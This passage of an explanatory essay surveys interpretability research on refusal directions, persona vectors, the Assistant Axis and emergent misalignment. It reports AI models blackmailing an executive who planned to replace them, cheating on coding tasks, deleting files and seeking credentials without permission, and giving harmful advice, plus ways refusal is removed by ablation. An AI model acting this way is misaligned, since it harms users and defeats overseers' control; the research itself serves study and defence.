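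Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the models refused. Joad and colleagues used a test set on which each unedited model refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma, steering along any of the directions raised both refusal rates above 90 percent. No direction made the model better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The choice of direction did affect the wording. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced responses emphasizing that Gemma was not human, and the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

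Removing directions gave a different result. Without the general safety direction, the models complied with only 2 to 14 percent of a common pool of requests they had previously refused. Removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds together raised compliance to between 70 and 87 percent.

A simple model reproduces most of this pattern. Suppose that each kind of refusal has a direction that mixes a shared core $c$ equally with a part of its own, $t_i$, with all of these vectors at right angles:

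$$d_i = \sqrt{0.5}\,c + \sqrt{0.5}\,t_i.$$

Any two of these directions have a cosine of 0.5, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues observed. Adding any $d_i$ also adds the core, which is why they all increase refusal. But removing a single $d_i$ removes only half of the core's squared length. Averaging all 11 directions shrinks the separate parts and leaves a direction with a cosine of about 0.96 to the core, so removing that average removes 92 percent of the core's squared length. The real directions are less regular, but this simplified model shows how refusal can have many directions and still be controlled through one.

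Joad and colleagues found more direct evidence of a shared core with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and reconstructs each activation from a few of them. For each of the 11 kinds of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features most distinctive of refused requests, out of 16,384 at a given layer of Gemma. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared on all 11 lists. The rest belonged to particular kinds of refusal, such as legal disclaimers or curt replies to unclear questions.

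The overlap may be smaller than it looks, because 10 of the 11 comparisons used the same pool of harmless requests. The shared features also don't have one stable meaning. GPT-4 labeled one of them as a sign of requests for hateful or defamatory messages in one dataset and of requests involving unsupported media in another. Joad and colleagues also cite research on refusal features that stay dormant until an edit suppresses other features.

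Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, measured how many dimensions an edit needs before adding more stops helping. For refusals of harmful requests in a 3-billion-weight Qwen model and Llama 3.1 8B, one was enough, and different extraction methods produced different directions that worked about equally well. They then instructed the models to refuse everything, including a request to explain how nuclear fission differs from fusion. No small set of directions seems to control these refusals. Removing five dimensions had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's answers incoherent.

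The two kinds of refusal can use almost the same words, but directions taken from safety refusals did little to stop instructed refusals. Wang and colleagues suggest that in Qwen the directions overlap with more general abilities. That would make sense, because refusing on instruction depends on following instructions, which a model has to do in nearly every task. The same overlap might explain Llama 2's resistance, since its system prompt is also an instruction, but this explanation probably doesn't hold for newer models. Wang and colleagues found that removing one direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests even when the prompt told the model to refuse them.

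Mistaken refusals of harmless requests may work differently from refusals of harmful ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found a consistent direction for refusals of harmful requests across tasks, and removing it cut those refusals from 68 to 20 percent. But the activations for harmless requests that the model wrongly refused overlapped with those for requests it answered. Joad and colleagues found that, in Gemma, the direction for mistaken refusals had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the direction for refusals of harmful requests.

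Most of these newer studies used models with about 7 to 9 billion weights, far fewer than the largest model that Arditi and colleagues tested. Joad and colleagues warn that models with 70 billion or more may have richer or more redundant circuitry, in which the directions might have different effects.

### Judging that a request is harmful

Arditi and colleagues found their direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. The models refused the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones, so the direction could represent either refusal or harmfulness, and they acknowledged that they could not tell which.

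To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model refused it. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the request, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

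The harmfulness direction, taken from the earlier position, also made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not distinguish it from the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm and telling the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from the correct "No" to "Certainly", which would be unexpected if the steering only made the model decline. Steering along the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No".

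The test provides stronger evidence for the harmfulness direction than for the refusal direction. A model steered along the refusal direction might answer "No" because it still considers the request harmless, or because the steering makes it say no to everything. A reader of Zhao and colleagues' post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* asked what would happen without the fixed choice of answers, and one of them replied that the model sometimes ignores the question and declines. Still, they showed that one direction changes the model's assessment of a request, and that another can produce refusal without reliably changing that assessment.

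*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similar separation in a multilingual model. The middle layers distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones along a direction shared by English and several Indian languages. The change that accompanied refusal was largest in late layers and nearly perpendicular to that direction, with cosines of at most 0.10. This would explain how a model can recognize harm in several languages but refuse much more reliably in some of them.

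An edit can stop a model from refusing harmful requests without removing its ability to recognize them. Arditi and colleagues edited Llama 3 8B in this way, then asked it which of five requests it should reject. It chose the same three as the original model, including a request for Molotov cocktail instructions, although its reasons no longer made sense.

Removing "this is harmful" would have wider effects than removing "I decline." A model without that judgment might stop refusing, but it might also fail to warn a user about to mix dangerous cleaning products, or to notice abuse in a message it was checking for a moderator. Removing only "I decline" leaves the judgment available for other purposes. Zhao and colleagues used this harm signal to build a detector of harmful requests. On requests that used persuasion to get past a Qwen model's safeguards, the detector was right 75 percent of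 the time, compared with 17.8 percent for a dedicated safety model. The signal also survived fine-tuning that trained models to accept harmful requests.

Moral judgment may be even more separate from the decision to refuse. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used stories, fables and ethical scenarios to identify a three-dimensional moral subspace in OLMo-3 7B. Removing the refusal direction cut the refusal rate from 25 percent to zero but barely changed the model's score on moral judgment, which was 0.73 compared with 0.75. Swapping parts of the activations between 42 matched pairs of requests showed that refusal responded to a narrow harm signal and to little else in the moral subspace. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside that subspace.

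This causal result comes from one model, and a similar test suggested that refusal in Llama 3.1 8B does draw on broader moral content. The separation between judging and refusing may also depend on training. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together to make refusal harder to bypass.

### Many judgments and one output

These studies suggest that refusal is more like an output habit that many judgments can trigger than like a value. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They found evidence that fine-tuning builds a general feature for harmful requests out of features for particular kinds of harm, which the model had learned earlier from ordinary text. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*,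 identified some of these inputs in a small Gemma model. One was a feature for infectious disease that was active on a question about a laboratory experiment. Strengthening it made the model refuse and mention concerns that matched the feature.

Researchers disagree about how much of the refusal mechanism fine-tuning creates. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, found that models sometimes refuse before any chat training, and that refusal directions from chat models also work in these base models. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of only 0.155 between the refusal directions before and after chat training, whereas the moral subspace had formed early and later training only rotated it. Perhaps fine-tuning builds on an existing tendency to different degrees in different models.

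Refusal is also likely to pass through a bottleneck because the model usually commits to it at the start of its answer and expresses it in a few stock phrases. Reblitz-Richardson found that the activations at the token just before the answer effectively use between 8 and 15 dimensions in each of four models, far fewer than at tokens within the request. A disposition such as cruelty has no similar point at which the model commits to it. It could affect what a model leaves out, whom it blames in a story, or which of two true remarks it makes to a grieving person, and each of those choices might depend on different computation.

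The refusal results therefore support the first premise for a behavior that is unusually easy to isolate. The harmfulness direction is somewhat more encouraging, because it seems to control a judgment rather than a stock response. But Zhao and colleagues changed that judgment by adding the direction, and they did not show that removing it would make a model stop recognizing harm wherever the judgment matters.

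Even refusal can depend on a model's persona. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) found that steering two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, toward a compliant persona could stop them from expressing a refusal they had already computed. Editing refusal alone therefore leaves out part of what determines whether a model refuses.

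## Character traits and personas as directions

Flattery, cruelty and altruism are closer to what people mean by values than refusal is. Researchers have looked for such traits with much the same arithmetic used to isolate refusal, and have now applied it to hundreds of traits and characters.

### How to compute a persona vector

A persona vector is the average difference between a model's activations when it shows a trait and when it doesn't. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) introduced the method for traits such as evil and sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily). *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) applied it to altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model.

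They started from a description of altruistic responses as emphasizing benefits to other people, often to the speaker's disadvantage. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 50 moral dilemmas on subjects such as charitable giving and helping coworkers. They then gave Qwen each dilemma with each of ten instructions, five encouraging altruism and five encouraging self-interest, for a total of 500 prompts.

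A model doesn't always follow such instructions, so Sun and Zhang had GPT-4.1-mini grade every response from 0 to 100 for altruism. They kept only the pairs in which the altruistic response scored at least 50 and the self-interested one scored below 50. They then averaged Qwen's activations over all the tokens of each response. As in the studies of refusal, they subtracted the mean for the self-interested responses from the mean for the altruistic ones.

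Sun and Zhang used the vector from layer 20 of Qwen's 28 layers because steering there had stable and interpretable effects. That is a sensible way to choose a layer for steering, but it is weak evidence of where altruism originates in the network, since edits to facts also work at layers that play no special part in recalling those facts.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adapts the method to models without chat training, which can only continue a text. The prompt describes a character called Alex, who is either malicious or kind, and the model writes what Alex does next.

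### Generous words and generous choices

Sun and Zhang tested the altruism vector on six games from economics. In the Dictator Game, a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. Qwen gave $15 on average. When Sun and Zhang added three times the vector to its activations, it gave as much as $55.

The reasons Qwen gave also changed. With the vector subtracted three times, the word "utility" appeared about 1.5 times per response, compared with 0.2 times without steering and 0.02 times with the vector added three times. The word "kind" showed the opposite pattern, rising from zero to 1.1 times per response. Steering along one direction therefore changed what the model did and how it justified it, not just its tone.

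But steering did not always affect the model's words and choices in the same way. In the Apology Game, the player has cost someone $100 and decides how much to pay in compensation. Strong steering tripled the altruism ratings but raised the payment by only half. In another game, the model chose how much money to entrust to a partner who had betrayed it. Steering with a second vector, for forgiveness, raised the forgiveness ratings but made the model less forgiving in practice. It wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent only around $30. A developer who graded only the text would have judged this intervention a success.

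Steering away from altruism was also unreliable. Subtracting up to twice the vector made Qwen slightly more selfish, but subtracting more made it offer more money in two of the games. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one line. Consistent with this, Qwen's ordinary responses had about the same strength along the vector as its responses to instructions to be selfish. If they are right, the vector separates altruism from everything else, and removing it would not reduce selfishness. *PERSONA* (2026), which combines vectors for the "Big Five" personality traits, uses a separate vector for each end of each trait, such as "dependable" and "careless".

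Even altruism seems to need more than one direction. One vector was for Qwen's own generosity, and another was for how generous it expected other players to be. The second vector changed those expectations more than the first did. All of these results come from one small model, and the same grader was used both in building the vectors and in scoring the results.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied whole characters rather than single traits in *The Assistant Axis*. They listed 275 roles, from consultant and debugger to ghost and leviathan, and had three open models answer 240 questions in each role under five different instructions, for 1,200 responses per role. They used a grading model to discard responses in which the model had not taken on the role, and to separate full role-play from answers that kept some of the assistant's identity. Averaging the activations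 within each remaining group gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

Lu and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variance, and so on. Although the role vectors have thousands of dimensions, a small number of components accounted for 70 percent of their variance: four in Gemma 2 27B, eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B.

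The first component was nearly the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other. The default helpful assistant was very close to the professional end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the default assistant's average activation minus the average over all fully played roles.

Steering showed that the axis affects behavior. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the assistant persona, it said it had been born in São Paulo. Steering toward the assistant persona made the models less likely to answer harmful questions when a prompt cast them as a character who would.

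Models also move along this axis without steering. In simulated conversations about coding or writing, they stayed near the assistant persona. They drifted away from it when a user confided emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature, sometimes with serious results. Llama ended one conversation by encouraging a user who wanted to leave the world behind.

To prevent drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum strength $\tau$ along the axis $v$ and corrected any activation $h$ that fell below it:

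$$h \to h - v \cdot \min(v \cdot h - \tau,\; 0).$$

They call this activation capping. Take $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\tau = 3$. An activation of $(4, 5)$ has strength 6.4, so it stays unchanged. An activation of $(1, 1)$ has strength 1.4, so the correction adds $1.6v$ and produces $(1.96, 2.28)$, which has strength 3.

Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, reduced harmful responses to role-play prompts by nearly 60 percent. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same, and a few settings slightly improved some of them. In replays of the troubling conversations, the capped models suggested that users also seek support from other people.

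This is one of the better results on specificity for any intervention on character, although Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold by comparing results on the same kinds of test. The prompts originally produced harmful answers between 65 and 89 percent of the time, so a 60 percent reduction still leaves roughly a quarter to a third of answers harmful. A developer also has to apply the cap whenever the model runs. An ablation can be built into the weights because it applies the same operation to every activation, but a cap changes only activations below a threshold, and subtracting a fixed matrix can't reproduce that.

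The axis also does not separate good characters from bad ones. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. Capping keeps a model near the assistant, a character its developers already trust, so if the assistant had a bad value, capping would preserve it.

### What averages leave out

Lu and colleagues analyzed averages over as many as 1,200 responses, and averaging removes much of what a character does. These results therefore don't show that character has only a few dimensions, or that a developer could find and adjust all of them.

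Suppose a model plays a con artist who flatters rich people and insults poor ones. Its activations have a strength of 3 along the flattery direction in half of the responses and −3 in the other half. The role vector is the average of these activations, so its flattery component is zero, even though this behavior defines the character. In general, the total variance of the activations is the variance between the role averages plus the average variance within each role, and an analysis of role vectors leaves out the variance within roles.

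Lu and colleagues tested the components outside their own dataset, on 18,777 responses to ordinary chat prompts, and found that they explained 19 to 34 percent of the variance in activations. The researchers suggest that the rest probably concerns the content and syntax of each response. That is plausible, but some of it could also concern how a character adapts to circumstances. Variance is also a poor measure of importance, since a direction that hardly varies in ordinary chats could still determine whether a model lies about a failed test.

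Low dimensionality also makes specificity harder. If hundreds of characters share a few dimensions, their directions have to overlap. For a large set of equally long vectors with 70 percent of their variance in $k$ dimensions, the squared cosine between two of them must average at least

$$\frac{0.7^2}{k}.$$

With Gemma's four components, ablating one role's direction would therefore remove at least 12 percent of another's squared length on average, and with Llama's 19, nearly 3 percent. The typical loss for unrelated directions in these models is only 0.01 or 0.02 percent. Some of the overlap is harmless, since few developers who remove the demon would mind weakening the villain too. But the narcissist and the poet are both among the roles least like Gemma's assistant, so ablating the narcissist could also weaken the poet, which developers may want to keep.

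The structure may partly reflect the meanings of the words researchers used to define the roles. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 171 emotions in Anthropic's commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5 by having it write stories about characters who felt each one. Two components, roughly how pleasant and how intense an emotion is, accounted for 41 percent of the variance among the vectors. The researchers were not very surprised, because they expected a simple model of word meanings might show similar structure in the same stories.

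Other sets of traits can be harder to reduce to a few directions. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) found that vectors for the Big Five personality traits had an average cosine of only about 0.09 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.08 in Gemma 3 27B. An average near zero can hide strong positive and negative cosines that cancel out, but these traits do not obviously reduce to one or two directions. The evidence supports the more modest claim that a few directions capture the broadest differences between characters.

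### Fifty-three traits in two models

Most studies of persona vectors test a handful of traits, often ones that are easy to steer. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The traits covered general personality and how a model behaves as a therapist, a teacher of young children, or an autonomous agent.

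For each trait, they scored how strongly the model showed it without steering, from 0 to 100, and measured how much the score rose when they added 2.5 times the vector. They called a trait natural if it started at 70 or more and gained at most 10 points, steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10, and intractable if it started low and stayed low or if they could not extract a usable vector.

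In Qwen, 28 traits were steerable, 24 were natural and one was intractable. In gpt-oss, the numbers were 18, 29 and 5, and evil was a separate case. All nine traits of a good agent, such as being resourceful and ethical, were natural in both models. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged which of the 17 therapist traits were desirable, and the judgments matched the models' defaults for 16. Steering had its largest effects on faults the models don't normally show, such as exaggeration and making things up.

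This pattern is limited evidence that a developer could edit out a bad value. Such a value would count as natural, because the model already has it. Zeng and colleagues only tried to increase traits, and a trait that starts at 85 has at most 15 points to gain. They did not systematically test whether subtracting the vector would suppress a default. Their largest effects therefore show how to add a trait that a model lacks, but the developer needs to remove one it has. They also did not compare their vectors with random vectors of the same length, so it is unclear how much of each effect was specific to the trait.

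Zeng and colleagues then steered Qwen with two vectors at once, testing all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. In 64 pairs, both traits remained strong. In 67, one trait persisted and the other weakened. In the remaining 40, both traits fell more than 20 points below the level each had reached alone. All 40 were among the 120 pairs in which both traits were steerable.

Some of this may be due to too much steering, because both vectors were applied at full strength at the same layer. The model shows natural traits even without steering, so there was also less of a steering effect to lose. Even so, a developer correcting several related faults at once could not assume that the effects would add up.

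Evil required a different method because gpt-oss refused to play an evil character, which left no positive responses to average. Zeng and colleagues instead computed the vector in a version of the model that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral, then added it to the original model. The average evil score rose as high as 62, but the scores were spread so widely that many responses must have been near one end of the scale or the other. When the model still refused, it often did so partway through its written reasoning, after detecting where the reasoning was heading.

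So a model can respond to a direction that the standard method fails to find in it. This is a problem for a developer searching for a bad value, because the method depends on the model displaying the trait when asked. Zeng and colleagues conclude that persona vectors are more useful for probing how a model's behavior is organized than for controlling it.

### The same trait in a different character

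Researchers usually compute a trait vector while the model acts as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, also computed vectors after prompting the model to adopt other personas. The vectors for a single trait, such as assertiveness, differed materially from one persona to another. Where they differed more, steering's effect on behavior and probes' ability to detect the trait also varied.

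A small calculation shows what this could do to an edit. Suppose a model flatters whenever the strength along the relevant direction exceeds 3. For the assistant that direction is $r$. When the model plays a salesperson it is $s$, and the cosine between the two is 0.6. A developer computes $r$ from the assistant's responses and permanently ablates it, so the assistant stops flattering. When the salesperson's activation is $5s$, the ablation leaves a strength along $s$ of

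$$5 \times (1 - 0.6^2) = 3.2,$$

and the salesperson goes on flattering. Every test on the assistant would show that the edit had worked.

The developer could compute the trait's vector under each of a dozen personas and remove all of those directions, but each removal would put more of the model's other behavior at risk, and users could still invent new personas. The problem can also arise without deliberate misuse, through the drift that Lu and colleagues observed. A long conversation with a distressed user can move a model away from the character in which the developer measured the trait, and the edit may be weakest there. Refusal has a similar weakness, since Zhong and Li found that it depends on the active persona.

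Some directions, however, are shared across characters. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used only the assistant's choices to find a direction that tracks which of two tasks a model prefers. Steering along it in Gemma 3 27B also changed the choices of six other personas. This is the best evidence here for coverage, because a single direction worked across characters with different preferences. But on open-ended prompts, the same steering could intensify whichever persona was active. And because the characters still prefer different things, removing the direction might make a cruel character less decisive without making it kinder.

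In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe a view on which training and instructions shape an assistant's persona, and the model works by predicting what that persona would do. On this view, cruelty in the assistant depends partly on which character the model is playing. The model also needs to represent cruelty to write a convincing villain or to recognize abuse in a user's message, so removing cruelty from the model entirely would damage those abilities. A developer could instead change only the assistant's character, but the model would still be able to play a cruel one.

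### Steering frontier models

Most of the open models in these studies have between 7 and 70 billion weights, though Gilg and colleagues also used one with 122 billion. Lu and colleagues note that none of theirs was a frontier model. Outside researchers can't steer most commercial models because they can't see the activations, so the evidence on larger systems comes mainly from Anthropic's work on its own models.

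In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet by holding individual sparse autoencoder features at artificially high or low values, which changed the model's demeanor, biases and stated goals. With one feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's plan to make a released model, Claude Fable 5, less effective on requests related to developing frontier language models without telling users. The planned methods included steering vectors. Anthropic later wrote in a revised system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, that such requests would go to an Opus model instead. The plan was meant to limit the model's usefulness for these tasks and did not involve changing its values.

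The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are more directly relevant to character, although emotions are usually less stable than traits. Sofroniew and colleagues found that adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity increased its preference for that activity, and adding the "hostile" vector reduced it. Anthropic's summary of the study also describes tests in which the model, acting as an email assistant, learned that a company executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model used blackmail in 22 percent of trials. Steering toward "desperate" raised that rate, and steering toward "calm" lowered it.

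The same two vectors affected how often the model cheated on programming tasks that had no honest solution. Adding the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more, and in some cases its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. An internal direction can therefore drive bad behavior that a reader would not notice from the text, so examining activations has an advantage over reading the output alone.

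Whether these vectors represent emotions is open to dispute. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that they may be proxies for the model's representation of its situation. Stories about desperate people also involve deadlines, threats and few options, so a vector computed from them could partly represent the emotion and partly the situation. Steering would work in either case. But if the vector captures only part of the situation, the rest could still produce the same behavior after the vector is removed.

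An emotion direction has other uses. Before the blackmail, the "desperate" vector was active while Claude read the executive's desperate emails. A model without that direction might be worse at recognizing desperation in people.

Steering also had quite different effects in a more powerful model, an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview. In the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that this version sometimes took destructive actions while coding, such as deleting files a user had not asked it to delete. Researchers cut off real transcripts just before such an action and let the model continue under steering. Persona vectors for "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" made it deliberate more and take destructive actions less often. Vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common.

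Calm had reduced blackmail and cheating in Sonnet 4.5. The models and behaviors differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that no emotion direction is simply good or bad. A developer who made a model calmer to prevent blackmail might also make it more careless with a user's files.

Some effects depended on the amount of steering. In one transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for passwords and other credentials it had no permission to use. Both strengthening and weakening a feature for unsafe and risky code reduced this behavior. With a stronger feature, the model recognized the danger and refused, while with a weaker one it never considered the search and used ordinary methods. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and its wrongness. Deleting it might therefore keep the model from thinking of a risky action in one situation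 and remove the warning against it in another.

These experiments show that steering can change consequential behavior in frontier models, but they changed activations during a run and did not test a permanent edit to the weights. Such an edit might not last, because Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers also struggled to attribute changes in behavior to particular internal representations. In some cases they learned more by searching the training data for phrases and commands that matched the bad behavior.

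## The misaligned persona feature and brief retraining

Most of the experiments on character added traits that a model lacked. Testing whether a developer can remove a bad disposition requires a model that has one, and in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found an easy way to produce such a model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 percent of the model's answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned.

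Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code mostly didn't cause it when the users in the examples asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The model seems to learn more from what the code implies about the assistant that wrote it than from the code itself.

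*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Stopping the fine-tuning early usually prevented it with little loss of task performance. Other researchers have produced the effect in much smaller models than those two, so its frequency probably depends a good deal on the training data and the test.

### How OpenAI found the toxic persona

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that training on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects had the same effect as training on insecure code. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also misaligned a reasoning model, o3-mini, which sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning. A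 reward conveys far less information than thousands of written answers, so Wang and colleagues suspected that training was drawing on something already in the model.

To find it, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of the base model behind GPT-4o. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after bad fine-tuning, and calculated how much the average activation of each feature $i$ had changed:

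$$\Delta_i = \bar a_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar a_i^{\,\text{before}}.$$

They averaged these changes over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features that had risen most. But a feature can rise without affecting behavior, so they steered the original GPT-4o along each of these. They kept the 10 that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than a tenth of the answers incoherent.

The strongest feature had the tenth-largest rise. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as Nazi war criminals and fictional villains. In chat logs, it was active on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards by having the model play a character. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Most of the other nine features related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

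Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a shorter account of the work, subtraction suppressed misalignment almost completely in the model trained on insecure code but only partly in the one trained on bad legal advice. Adding the direction strongly enough to cause misalignment also made some answers incoherent or cut them short.

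The increase in this one feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This is slightly weaker evidence because Wang and colleagues had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the features, though they report that one would have been enough to put the most relevant features at the top. The feature's activity rose when 5 percent of the training examples were bad, whereas misalignment became visible only at 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code. The feature was also more active in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on programming tests. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive.

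### More than one kind of misalignment

A single feature can detect misalignment without accounting for everything a misaligned model does. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend breaking the law more often but did not increase its factual errors, whereas steering with a satire feature did. Among the fine-tuned models, those trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about wanting control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Wang and colleagues compared these behavior profiles and found that no misaligned model's profile matched that of any single feature.

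Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found the same variety on a larger scale in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They measured eight kinds of misaligned behavior in eight open models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could have very different rates of each kind. A developer who checked only the overall rate might remove the most common kind and miss a rarer one that mattered more.

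### The assistant persona feature

Wang and colleagues had looked only at features that became more active. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* covered the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most. The feature with the largest drop was most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages, and in web documents it was active on instructional writing that resembled ChatGPT's usual tone. The researchers called it the "assistant persona" feature.

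Restoring it brought misalignment below 1 percent in all of OpenAI's misaligned models and kept incoherence below 1 percent. This worked better than subtracting the toxic persona, and it fits the finding by Lu and colleagues that keeping a model near the assistant end of their axis reduces harmful answers. But for many of the features that restored good behavior, suppressing them in the original model did little to make it misbehave. OpenAI therefore distinguishes features that drive misalignment from features that protect against it.

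A toy model shows how the two kinds could work together. Let $t$ be the strength of the toxic persona and $a$ the strength of the assistant persona, and suppose the model misbehaves whenever

$$t - a > 0.$$

The original model has $t = 0$ and $a = 3$. Bad fine-tuning changes these to $t = 2$ and $a = 1$, so the difference $t - a$ is 1 and the model misbehaves. Either lowering $t$ to 0 or raising $a$ to 3 repairs the model by bringing the difference to −1. In the original model, raising $t$ to 4 causes misbehavior, since $4 - 3 = 1$, but lowering $a$ to 0 does not, since $0 - 0 = 0$.

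Here, the two numbers only affect which character answers, and neither contains the villain's opinions or the assistant's advice. If GPT-4o works at all like this, the toxic persona feature is a good place to control the misalignment, but its location is weak evidence of where the model stores what it needs to act badly.

### One direction in many models

Two other studies from 2025, which Wang and colleagues summarize, also suggest that emergent misalignment has a simple handle. Turner and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a model that would produce it. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a low-rank adapter, a small matrix that is added to an existing one. In the simplest case the adapter had rank one and affected a single matrix:

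$$W' = W + uv^{\top}, \qquad W'x = Wx + u\,(v \cdot x).$$

The adapter writes only along $u$, by an amount that depends on the input. For a square matrix of width 5,120, the adapter has 10,240 adjustable numbers, compared with about 26 million in the matrix itself. Those numbers could hardly store all the information a misaligned model uses when it discusses Ponzi schemes, dictators and dangerous drugs. More likely, the adapter makes the model use information it already contained.

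Soligo and colleagues worked with similar models and computed a vector by subtracting the mean activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. Adding this vector made a normal model misaligned, and ablating it made many different misaligned models behave better. They also found separate vectors for particular kinds of misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-14B, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports. Training had shifted their activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity score of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. This makes it more plausible that one repair could work for several sources of misalignment, at least within a single model.

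Some directions for good behavior also survive the bad training. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a 70-billion-weight Llama model whose misalignment rate rose from zero to 40.7 percent after training on risky financial advice. Steering along an honesty direction computed from the original model made the misaligned model more honest than the original, but lowered its misalignment rate only to between 20.8 and 24.2 percent. So the model could still use its old representation of honesty, and its misalignment involved more than a lack of honesty.

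### Re-alignment with a few examples

The simplest repair, further fine-tuning, did not require knowing these directions. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had misaligned with 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps, 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned, which amounted to one ambiguous case. When they instead used correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, 0.5 percent of answers were misaligned after the same number of steps.

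Wang and colleagues report the number of retraining examples inconsistently. Their main text gives 35 steps of four examples each as 120 examples, but 35 times four is 140. Their results table gives 200, and their abstract says "a few hundred", a phrase they kept in the version published at ICLR in 2026. OpenAI's shorter account gives 30 steps, or 120 examples, to reach zero misalignment, which is consistent with four examples per step. The best estimate is therefore 120 examples of secure code, 2 percent of the number that had caused the misalignment.

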